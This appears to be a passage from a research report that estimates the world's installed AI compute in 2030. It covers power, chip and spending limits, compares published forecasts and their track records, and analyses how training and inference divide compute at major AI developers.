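| Transformers | 2–3 years | end of 2027 to end of 2028 |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years | end of 2025 |
| Grid connection, in the slowest areas | 5–10 years | 2020 to 2025 |

A developer who orders a large gas turbine today may not receive it by 2030. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of the April report, so new buyers face a long queue. Transformers are less of a problem because developers can still order them in time for 2030.

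Connection queues are a poor guide to what developers will build. In Texas, the queue for large electricity users grew from 63 GW in December 2024, about three-quarters of it for data centres, to over 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW, and the IEA expects developers to complete a limited and uncertain share of the projects. The queue still slows serious projects because the grid operator has to study each application. Many grid operators now ask for larger deposits or prioritise sites that are ready to build.

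Local opposition also causes delays. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion. At the IEA's cost per kilowatt, those projects would total 2.0–2.5 GW, or several times as much if the $98 billion excludes chips. Developers cannot easily avoid neighbours. Of the 21 large AI data centres that Kauf counts under construction in the United States, 19 are less than 65 km from a city of at least 100,000 people.

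Efforts to halt, pause or ban data-centre construction have not stopped the building boom. Industrial Info Resources, which tracks industrial projects, counted $160 billion of US data-centre projects due to start in the fourth quarter of 2026. Opposition can also delay new transmission lines and power plants by years, and these delays probably matter more for reaching a total of 150 GW or more than the projects it cancels.

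### What the largest sites show about build speed

Since August 2024, developers have raised the record for compute at a single site about tenfold. The table lists selected records from Epoch AI's data. The last three rows were forecasts when Epoch AI published them in June 2026.

| Date | Site | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | 100,000 H100e |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
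| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million |
| January 2028 | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

Colossus 2 had no chips running in early September 2025 and 560,000 H100e by April 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI described it as the world's largest AI data centre, so at least its rank matches the forecast.

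From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the record would double about every ten months instead of every seven. This may not be a real slowdown, because a site can go from empty land to operation in under two years. Some of the largest sites of 2028 may therefore not have been visible to Epoch AI's researchers in June 2026.

These sites are good evidence that construction can be fast. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. But that time runs from the start of construction, so it leaves out any years the developer spent waiting for a connection. The fastest projects are also among the best funded, so ordinary sites will probably take longer.

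Building enough sites is harder than building large ones. Going from 30 GW to 300 GW in five years requires adding an average of 54 GW a year, or roughly one new gigawatt site every week. Construction can lag far behind plans. Epoch AI projects that the US sites of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, will exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only the 0.3 GW in Abilene was running in April 2026.

The largest training runs may need more power than any one site can supply. S&P Global reports EPRI's estimate that they will each draw 4–16 GW by 2030, while the largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW. Developers could spread a run across several sites linked by fibre-optic cable. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. The power available at any one site is therefore unlikely to limit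 total AI compute worldwide.

### Ways round the grid

Developers can generate their own electricity. By June 2026, US data-centre developers had planned 47 GW of on-site gas power, according to Kauf. Satellite images show that about a fifth of the projects have begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

A data centre without a grid connection needs spare generators in case some fail, and enough capacity for sudden jumps in demand. The IEA estimates that developers have to build 30–70% more generating capacity than the site draws. If its 15–27 GW refers to generating capacity, that could power 9–21 GW of data centres. Gas power can also be installed quickly when a developer already has the equipment. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days with gas turbines. Nitrogen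 dioxide levels in nearby Memphis neighbourhoods then spiked, and effects like this turn residents against later projects.

Batteries smooth the power draw of AI servers, which can swing by more than half of a site's capacity within a second. The IEA expects data centres to install 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030. Batteries can also power a site during a brief shortage, but they run down after a few hours and don't generate electricity.

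The grid could power many more data centres if they used less electricity at peak times. Grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so most of the time the grid has spare capacity. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, by partly shutting down during those peaks. That is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year, a small loss compared with waiting years for a connection.

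Ostrovsky objects that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Developers would have to pause or move work at short notice, and utilities would have to trust them to do it. Spare generating capacity is also little help where the local transmission lines are full. Still, even half of the possible gain would exceed the IEA's whole forecast for on-site gas.

Building data centres abroad spreads the load over more grids. Juijn and colleagues count almost 24 GW of announced gigawatt-scale projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, and expect Europe to have about 21 GW by 2031. Together that is about 15% of 300 GW. The projects outside Europe are more likely to be delayed, and those in the Gulf are the most exposed. Epoch AI thinks a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the growth of compute, but could slow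 data-centre construction and disrupt investment from the region.

Most of the growth therefore depends on the United States, which had about 21 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, counting all chips sold. Adding the 76 GW from flexible demand and 9–21 GW from on-site gas brings the total to 106–118 GW, with no new power plants on the grid. If that is 70% of the world's capacity, the worldwide total is at least 150 GW. Developers won't obtain all the flexible capacity, but utilities will also build new plants, so 150 GW is a reasonable low estimate.

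A world total of 300 GW would require about 210 GW in the United States, well above the 120 GW that all of US industry used on average in 2025. Flexible demand and on-site gas would cover only about half of the increase needed to reach 210 GW. Utilities would have to supply most of the rest from power plants and transmission lines that they have already started or will start in the next year or two.

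## How large could the installed base be in 2030, and how uncertain is that?

At the end of 2030, the world will probably have AI chips equivalent to between 260 million and 890 million H100s, with a central estimate of 480 million. That is roughly 5 to 18 times the likely total at the end of 2026, and running the chips would take 100 to 350 GW of data centres. These figures come from a simple calculation that combines the limits set by chips, money and electricity. The range for each limit is a judgement, so the result is only an illustration.

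### Why the tightest limit decides

Chip production, budgets and power each limit how many AI chips can go into use, and the tightest limit sets the total. If factories can make 100 million H100e in a year, buyers can afford 80 million and data centres can power 60 million, then only about 60 million will go into use. A bigger budget wouldn't raise that number until more power was available. Fitzgerald reports, for example, that in October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. In 2025 the tightest limit was chip production, which Epoch AI found was held back by packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

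A forecaster who estimates each limit separately and then takes the lowest central estimate will usually end up too high. Suppose each of three limits is equally likely to be 400 million or 800 million H100e. Each limit averages 600 million, but the total reaches 800 million only if all three are high. If the limits are independent, that happens one time in eight, so the average total is 450 million.

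Bad timing can lower the total further, because factories can't recover unused production time. If a power shortage halves chip orders in 2028, factories can't make the missing chips in 2029 on top of a full year's output. But the limits are somewhat flexible. Buyers pay more for efficient chips when power is scarce, and high prices during a chip shortage encourage manufacturers to expand.

### Setting the three limits

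The chip limit has a median of 700 million H100e, which lies between the totals factories could reach if 30% or 50% of EUV capacity went to AI in 2030. The electricity limit has a median of 550 million H100e. This is based on about 210 GW of AI data centres and 0.39 kW per H100e, the geometric midpoints of the earlier ranges of 150–300 GW and 0.3–0.5 kW.

The spending limit is harder to estimate. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that analysts expect capex of $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1–1.2 trillion in every year from 2027 to 2030. How much compute this buys depends on price-performance. The earlier spending projections assumed gains of 30% a year, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the gain since 2023 at 49% a year after inflation. Most of that gain came with the switch to Blackwell, so the next few years could easily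 differ. Starting from sales of 33 million H100e in 2026, the spending analysts expect would bring the total to about 450 million by the end of 2030 if price-performance improves by 30% a year, or 640 million if it improves by 49%.

Construction costs give a similar answer. The analysts' forecasts add up to $5.4 trillion from 2026 to 2030. If 75% of that goes to AI, and hyperscalers account for 71% of AI spending worldwide, the worldwide total will be about $5.7 trillion. S&P Global (2026) puts the capital cost of a data centre at $25–30 billion per gigawatt, while the IEA's figure is $40–50 billion. Amazon's New Carlisle site is in between, at about $32 billion per gigawatt, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $35 billion for 1.1 GW. At $25–50 billion per gigawatt, $5.7 trillion would add 115–230 GW to the existing 30 GW, enough for roughly 370–650 million H100e. The calculation below uses a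 median of 650 million, on the assumption that spending will exceed the analysts' forecasts, as it did in 2026.

| Limit on the total at the end of 2030 | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 700 million H100e | 350 million to 1.4 billion |
| Money | 650 million | 325 million to 1.3 billion |
| Electricity | 550 million | 275 million to 1.1 billion |

### Combining them

Each range extends a factor of two either way, and the calculation treats each limit as log-normal, so that doubling is as likely as halving. If the limits are independent, the chance that the total exceeds any given size is:

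chance for the total = chance that chips allow it × chance that money allows it × chance that electricity allows it

| Total exceeds | Chips allow it | Money allows it | Electricity allows it | All three allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million H100e | 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 440 million | 86% | 82% | 70% | 50% |
| 550 million | 72% | 65% | 50% | 23% |
| 720 million | 47% | 40% | 26% | 5% |

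The median total is 440 million H100e, 20% below the lowest of the three medians, and the 90% range is 250 to 720 million.

In reality, the limits tend to move together. More efficient chips raise both the compute that factories can make and the compute that a gigawatt can run. Higher AI revenue can buy a larger share of EUV capacity or pay for on-site power. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of limits, the median rises to 480 million H100e and the 90% range widens to 260–890 million. That correlation is a guess, but it is more realistic than assuming none, so this is the better estimate. At 0.39 kW per H100e, the median corresponds to about 190 GW of facility power and the range to about 100–350 GW.

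The calculation ignores chip retirements. These could remove about a quarter of a 480 million total if chips lasted three years, but only 1–2% if they lasted six. The loss would be smaller if electricity were the tightest limit, because owners could use the freed power to run new chips.

The next table shows how much each limit matters by fixing it at the bottom or top of its range while the other two stay uncertain and independent.

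| Limit | Median total if this limit is at the bottom | Median total if it is at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 275 million H100e | 540 million |
| Money | 325 million | 480 million |
| Chips | 350 million | 470 million |

The electricity limit affects the result most, mainly because it has the lowest median. Its uncertainty comes slightly more from the number of gigawatts than from the efficiency of the chips. But the three medians are close, so a modest revision could make money or chips the most influential limit. Raising a single limit changes the total much less than lowering it does. Doubling the chip limit raises the median total by only 7%, while halving it lowers the median total by 20%.

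### How published forecasts compare

Few published forecasts give a total for the world's AI chips, so most have to be converted into one. Tomales Bay Capital's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), an investor memo, cites a forecast by the property firm JLL that total data-centre capacity will grow from 103 to 200 GW by 2030. If all the growth is for AI, AI capacity will rise from 30 to 127 GW. McKinsey expects demand for data-centre capacity to almost triple by 2030, with AI making up about 70% of it. Applying that growth and share to JLL's 103 GW would give about 215 GW of AI capacity, although the two firms may count existing capacity differently.

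The table gives facility power and converts it to H100e at 0.39 kW each for 2030 and 0.30 kW each for 2031. Dean's row uses Dean's own figures for both. As before, US forecasts assume the US has 70% of the world's AI capacity.

| Forecast and date | Year | Method and what it counts | Power | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | 2027 | Chip supply; all AI chips | 62 GW | 100 million H100e |
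| EPRI and Epoch AI, August 2025 | 2030 | US AI capacity, scaled up | over 70 GW | over 180 million |
| IEA, April 2026 | 2030 | Electricity use of AI-focused sites | 75–90 GW | 190–230 million |
| JLL, cited May 2026 | 2030 | All data centres, less today's non-AI capacity | 127 GW | 330 million |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | 2030 | US AI capacity, scaled up | 140 GW | 360 million |
| IEA, April 2026 | 2030 | AI server shipments | up to 170 GW | up to 440 million |
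| Vanguard, 2026 consensus | 2030 | Hyperscaler capex, converted to chips | 180–250 GW | 450–640 million |
| McKinsey, undated | 2030 | Demand for all data centres, 70% of it AI | about 215 GW | 550 million |
| AI Futures Project, May 2026 | 2030 | Chip supply; all AI chips | 300 GW | 770 million |
| RAND, 2025 | 2030 | Power demand if chip supply keeps growing exponentially | up to 327 GW | up to 840 million |
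| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | 2030 | Chip supply; all AI chips | 435 GW | 1.1 billion |
| Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, 2025 | 2030 | Past growth of Nvidia's stock, applied to all chips | 500 GW | 1.3 billion |
| Juijn and colleagues, June 2026 | 2031 | AI Futures Project's revision, extended a year | 370 GW | 1.2 billion |

The highest forecast for 2030 is about seven times the lowest, and most of the gap comes from differences in method. Forecasts based on chip supply or past growth are all above 750 million H100e, while those based on electricity or data-centre construction are mostly below 450 million. The chip-based forecasts largely leave out whether there will be enough electricity to run the chips, and the construction-based ones mostly assume that recent growth in chip sales will slow soon.

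The number of rows overstates how much independent evidence there is. Four of the forecasts build on the AI Futures Project's work, and Epoch AI contributed to three of the others.

### How the forecasts have done so far

Only the earliest forecasts have had time to be tested, and only over a year or two.

| Forecast | Projected | Latest figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean: total at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million | 10% too low |
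| Dean: total at the end of 2026 | 40 million | about 50 million | 20% too low |
| *AI in 2030*: growth of 2.3 times in 2025 | 15 million | about 20 million | 23% too low |
| Epoch AI: hyperscaler capex, first quarter of 2026 | $155.1 billion | $156.1 billion | 0.6% too low |

Dean's total for 2025 was close partly because two errors offset each other. Dean put the stock at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and projected 2.1-fold growth in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled that year, which implies a starting point of 6.7 million. Dean's starting point was therefore about 27% too high, and the projected growth was too low. The forecast for 2026 is further off because the high starting point offsets less of the error in growth. The latest figure for 2026 is a projection from sales earlier in the year, so it could still change.

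Dean's power forecast did worse. It gave 15 GW for 2025, about half of the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimates all the chips sold by then would need. Dean allowed 0.75 kW for each H100e and Epoch AI allows 1.5 kW, so the forecast could be nearly right in H100e and still be wrong by a factor of two in gigawatts. Spending also rose faster than Dean expected. Dean forecast $600 billion for AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but Goldman Sachs puts worldwide AI-related investment at $1 trillion in 2026. Goldman Sachs may count some investment that Dean left out, so the gap could be smaller.

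*AI in 2030* gives a growth rate for Nvidia's chips over several years, so 2025 alone isn't quite a fair test of it. The rate could also be too low for the first years and too high by 2030. At that rate, the total would pass one billion in 2030, which is possible only if all three limits are near the top of their ranges.

Epoch AI's capex forecast was accurate, but it looked only one quarter ahead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that hyperscalers had spent $140.6 billion in the previous quarter. Applying growth of 70% a year to that figure gives about $160 billion for the next quarter, which was off by less than 3%. The same trend gives $770 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027. It may already be too low, since it implies about $204 billion for five companies in the third quarter, and Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion for four of them. The two measure capex differently,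 so this is only weak evidence.

These records show that recent forecasts were too low, which is a reason not to trust the most cautious ones for 2030. They are much weaker evidence about whether growth will last. When Dean published in April 2025, companies had already ordered most of the chips they would install that year, so the result hardly tests whether the forecast could predict a change in growth. Growth can also change quickly, as it did after the surge of 2023. Overestimating the growth factor by 10% every year from 2027 would make the 2030 total 46% too high.

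The test itself is imprecise, since the difference between 18 and 20 million H100e is well within the uncertainty of Epoch AI's sales estimates.

### Shocks that hit several limits at once

A fall in investment could shrink the 2030 installed base more than anything else short of a physical disaster. The five hyperscalers that own most of the world's AI compute sell similar services and answer to the same investors, so they would probably cut spending together. If the four largest spenders' combined capex reached $1.04 trillion in 2027, halved in 2028 and then grew 23% a year, total sales would be about 320 million H100e by the end of 2030, assuming price-performance improves 30% a year. If capex instead grew 23% every year after 2027, the total would be about 620 million.

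A fall in spending would also tighten the other limits later, because chipmakers would order fewer EUV machines and utilities would postpone power plants. Supply could then not recover as fast as spending. Suppliers would have to cut chip prices, which would partly offset the fall. The installed base would still grow, because even much lower sales would add to it.

A crisis in Taiwan would first reduce the supply of chips. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* estimates that South Korea made only 6% of leading-edge AI chips in 2025 and the United States 3%, so US factories would have to increase their output about thirtyfold to replace Taiwan's. In the earlier example, a one-year stoppage that also delayed expansion cut chip sales by 43%. Applying the same cut to the chip limit lowers the median total from 440 million to 350 million H100e, a fall of only 20%, because a shortage of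 electricity or money might have kept some of the lost chips from being installed anyway. But a crisis that serious would also frighten investors, which would lower the money limit and reduce the total further. The 90% range covers ordinary uncertainty about chip production but doesn't explicitly include the chance of a war or blockade, so its low end is probably somewhat too high.

A law that blocks data centres in one country may move chips to another. Juijn and colleagues similarly think a European policy to attract more data centres would leave the world total unchanged because chip production is already close to its maximum. This argument works only while chips are the tightest limit. If electricity is tighter, blocking data centres in the US would shrink the total, because few other countries could connect as many gigawatts by 2030.

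An international limit on the development of advanced models would reduce the installed base much more. Developers would need fewer chips for training, and investors would expect less revenue from future models, so the amount of money available for chips would fall everywhere at once. Some of the chips freed from training would serve existing models, which would partly offset the fall in sales. The size of that offset depends on whether customers would keep increasing their use of models that had stopped improving.

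### What could push the total higher

The total could exceed one billion H100e only if the limits on chips, money and electricity all turn out to be high. The estimated chance of that is about 0.2% if the limits are independent and about 2% if they have a correlation of 0.5. Both figures are rough because they depend on judged ranges, but the tenfold difference shows how much the chance of a very high total depends on whether the limits are correlated.

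Strong demand is most likely to move them. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year as OpenAI and Anthropic competed for compute. High prices give chipmakers a reason to divert factory capacity from phones and developers a reason to pay for their own power plants. But new factories and grid connections take so long that most of these decisions would have to be made by 2028 to make a difference by 2030.

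AI could also speed up its own supply chain by designing better chips or running factories more efficiently. Even in AI 2027's scenario of very fast progress, Dean expected only a small effect at first. The average chip made in 2027 would have 2.4 times the H100's performance per area, compared with 2.2 times on the existing trend, a gain of 9%. Later gains could be larger, but better designs would still require EUV machines, memory factories and power lines. For the 2030 total, cheaper and more efficient chips would probably matter more than faster construction, because they provide more compute for the same money and electricity.

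## How is AI compute divided between training and inference today?

Inference probably took between 56% and 75% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Its share was lower at the largest model developers, around half, and seems to have risen there since. OpenAI's split is the best documented, while only rough guesses exist for most other chips.

### OpenAI's spending in 2024 and 2025

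OpenAI owned very few chips in 2024, so its cloud bills show how it used nearly all its compute. Epoch AI took the figures from press reports about documents that OpenAI had given investors. These listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute. The research cost was amortised, meaning spread across the accounts for "multiple years", so OpenAI had paid more than $1 billion for research compute that year. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion.

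| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $5.0 billion | about $8 billion |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | about $8 billion |
| Total | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Inference share | 26% | about 50% |

Epoch AI combined training and research into R&D because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them. It also assumed that OpenAI spread the cost of its research compute over two years, but this assumption makes little difference. Inference's share in 2024 would be 31% if OpenAI had charged the full cost to one year, and 23% if it had spread the cost over three.

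A bigger weakness is that the documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The totals are still plausible, because OpenAI had about $3.7 billion of revenue that year and reportedly lost a lot of money, which fits a compute bill of $6–7 billion. Inference costs of $1.8 billion would leave a margin of about 50%, which Epoch AI also considers plausible.

The figures leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI thinks this was probably less than OpenAI's own inference spending, because Microsoft's versions reportedly earned less revenue. Even if Microsoft had matched OpenAI's $1.8 billion, inference would have been 42% of the combined total in 2024.

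OpenAI's R&D spending grew about 1.6-fold in 2025, while its inference spending grew about 4.5-fold. The even split is an average for the year, so if inference's share rose steadily from its 2024 level, it was already above half by December.

### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

For 2026, the best figures come from Anthropic, which published its accounts when it applied to list its shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives total compute costs for the first half of the year, and Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026) gives them for the third quarter. Comparing these totals with revenue gives a rough idea of the split between training and inference.

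The last two columns show inference's share of Anthropic's compute spending if the company spends 30 or 50 cents on inference for every dollar of revenue and the rest of its compute spending goes to R&D. The 2025 figures are from press reports that Epoch AI cites.

| Period | Revenue | Compute cost | Inference share at 30 cents | Inference share at 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | 20% | 33% |
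| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 55% | 91% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $9.9 billion | 52% | 86% |

The true cost could be outside this range. Epoch AI considers gross margins of 40–80% for 2025, which would put the cost of inference at 20 to 60 cents per dollar of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's whole compute bill was 58 cents per dollar of revenue, so its inference can't have cost more than that.

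Inference's share of Anthropic's compute spending therefore almost certainly rose. For it to have stayed the same, inference costs per dollar of revenue would have had to fall by more than 60%. Models become cheaper to run, so Anthropic may have cut these costs, but probably not by that much in under a year. The main caveat is that the 2025 figure covers cloud compute, while the 2026 figures also include other infrastructure.

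Inference's starting share may be higher than the table suggests. Epoch AI estimates that cloud companies' sales of Anthropic's models brought in 20–25% of Anthropic's inference revenue in 2025 and used about 10% of its compute. If all inference used compute in the same proportion to revenue, inference would have used 40–50% of Anthropic's compute. Either way, R&D used more than half that year.

Shares of spending can differ from shares of chips. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion of its third-quarter total on short-term contracts, which it says cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. If short-term compute cost 50% more, it would account for half of the spending but only 40% of the capacity. If Anthropic used the short-term compute mainly to serve a surge in customers, the table overstates inference's share of capacity.

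Anthropic's R&D spending has kept growing too. You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annual compute bill was $433 million in 2023. If inference costs 30 cents per dollar of revenue, R&D spending rose from an average of $1.4 billion a quarter in 2025 to $4.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Some of what Anthropic counts as R&D compute may be internal inference. The company began publishing how it allocates compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of its R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. If all of that was inference and R&D was half of Anthropic's compute, internal inference would be 6% of the total. The share would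 be lower if the 12% includes experiments that AI agents launched.

OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That figure doesn't show how much will go to inference.

### How little goes to final training runs

The final training runs of released models use a small share of R&D compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on these runs for the models it released between early 2024 and early 2025. That was 10% of its R&D compute spending and 7% of all its compute spending. The rest of the R&D compute spending went to experiments, synthetic data, research, and models that OpenAI never released.

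GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, accounts for most of the $500 million. Epoch AI estimated its cost from the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the price of renting the chips:

cost = number of chips × hours × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI's ranges are 40,000–100,000 H100s running for 90–165 days, at $1.50–3 per H100 per hour. The total cost is about $390 million at the geometric midpoints of those ranges, $130 million at the lowest values and $1.2 billion at the highest. Even at the highest cost, final training runs would be only about a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute spending.

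In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
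| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A developer that is behind the leaders could skip some experiments by copying what worked for others, so it might spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this explanation, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

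These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations could differ. Chips used for experiments often sit idle between runs or while researchers fix errors, so a dollar probably buys fewer operations in experiments than in a final run.

A single run is also small compared with a developer's whole fleet. Consider a run of 10^26 operations, a size that often appears in AI regulation. An H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers is about 989 trillion operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. At the 40% utilisation that Dean assumes:

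10^26 ÷ (989 trillion × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 8,000 years on one H100

A developer could finish the run in 100 days with about 29,000 H100s. At $2 per H100-hour, it would cost $140 million, or 1.4% of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the run would use 0.7% of that fleet's annual capacity.

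Reinforcement learning tends to use chips inefficiently, because the model spends much of the time generating text. At 10% utilisation, the run's operations would take 32,000 H100e-years, or 2.7% of the fleet's annual capacity.

Most of Anthropic's recent models were smaller than this example. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and many with far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

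backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the same statement to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, and adds that McCandlish clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations.

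Ten final training runs of 10^26 operations each, at 40% utilisation, would use about 7% of the annual capacity of Anthropic's end-2025 fleet. Anthropic has expanded its fleet since then, so the share in 2026 would be lower. Other R&D could use much of the remaining capacity. If final runs use about 10% of R&D compute, as they did at OpenAI, R&D as a whole uses about ten times as much compute as those runs.

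### What the five largest developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers used at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity it disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Estimated share of Google's chips |
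| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its data centres |
| Total | 6.1 million | | |

If the errors in these estimates are independent, the total is probably between 5.2 and 7.5 million H100e. About 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming chips take one quarter to install. The five developers therefore used about 38% of this compute (range roughly 33–47%).

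OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable, because an estimate based on its cloud spending gives nearly the same result, 1.64 million H100e. Anthropic's is less reliable, because it comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, almost three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic spent only 42% as much on cloud compute as OpenAI did in 2025. This gap could be because Anthropic uses many cheaper chips from Google and Amazon, and may have added most of its capacity late in the year.

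Google DeepMind's figure depends mostly on guesses about how Google divides its chips. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

50% × 35% + 50% × 57% = 46% of Google's running chips

The cloud half counts partly as DeepMind's because it includes running Gemini, DeepMind's main model, for business customers. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's overall share could be from one-third to two-thirds.

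An even split between R&D and inference is a reasonable assumption for the five together, though the evidence for 2025 suggests that R&D's share was slightly larger. OpenAI's split was about even, and Anthropic used most of its compute for R&D. Epoch AI infers that DeepMind used roughly 1 million H100e for R&D, or about 63% of its total, but this estimate is weak evidence because it is based on an Alphabet spending category that also includes staff, legal and philanthropic costs. Inference's share was probably rising during the year, so it may have been higher in December than these averages suggest.

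### What the rest of the world's compute does

About 9.9 million H100e were running outside the five developers. Epoch AI's figures imply rough sizes for three parts of this.

| Use | Compute, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommendation systems and other core business | about 0.8 million H100e |
| Google's internal uses outside DeepMind | about 0.7 million |
| Microsoft's serving of OpenAI models | up to 0.4 million |
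| Everything else | about 8 million |

Meta's systems for choosing posts and advertisements make trillions of recommendations a day. Google runs similar systems for advertising, and also runs search, maps and translation. Most of the compute for these systems probably goes to inference. Meta trains its recommendation models on "thousands" of GPUs. If one training run uses 5,000 H100s and total R&D takes ten times as much, R&D would use about 6% of the 0.8 million H100e. Meta may well train several such models at once, so the share could be a few times higher.

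The remaining 8 million H100e are much harder to classify. Epoch AI doesn't break them down, but thinks likely users include smaller language-model developers and companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Others train or run models for images, sound, biology and robotics. Many of these users rent their chips from cloud companies, which may not know what the chips are used for.

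Companies that host open-weight models use nearly all their compute for inference, because someone else has already trained the model. Smaller developers spend heavily on R&D, but many are tiny. At $2 per chip-hour, MiniMax and Z.ai's combined $357 million in R&D compute spending would rent about 20,000 chips for a year, or 0.2% of the 9.9 million H100e.

R&D could still take a large part of the remainder. Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own models, and Epoch AI knows little about how much compute those projects use. Universities and new companies may train and test models for years before they have many users. A range of 60–90% for inference allows for these possibilities, but it is a judgement, and no one has measured the actual share.

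### The global estimate

Combining the two groups gives inference's share of the world's running AI compute:

inference share = 38% × 50% + 62% × (60% to 90%) = 56% to 75%

That is 9 to 12 million of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Others use 60% for inference | Others use 90% for inference |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 56% | 75% |
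| Only 12 million H100e are running | 55% | 70% |
| The five developers use 40% for inference | 52% | 71% |
| The five developers use 60% for inference | 60% | 79% |

The largest uncertainty is how much of its compute the rest of the world uses for inference. Raising the assumed share for that group from 60% to 90% raises the global inference share by 15 to 19 percentage points, while raising the five developers' share from 40% to 60% adds only about eight. If everyone else used only 40% of their compute for inference, the global share would fall to 44%, so the conclusion that inference uses most of the world's compute depends on a guess about that group.

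The estimate also includes recommendation systems, which many discussions of AI compute omit. An estimate for language models alone should give more weight to the five developers, and would probably show a lower inference share.

### Where Deloitte's figures come from

In a widely quoted set of figures, the consulting firm Deloitte puts inference at a third of all AI compute in 2023, half in 2025 and two-thirds in 2026. Its only source for these figures is an article that Rodrigo Liang wrote for the World Economic Forum on 3 January 2025. Liang has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded SambaNova, which sells chips for inference.

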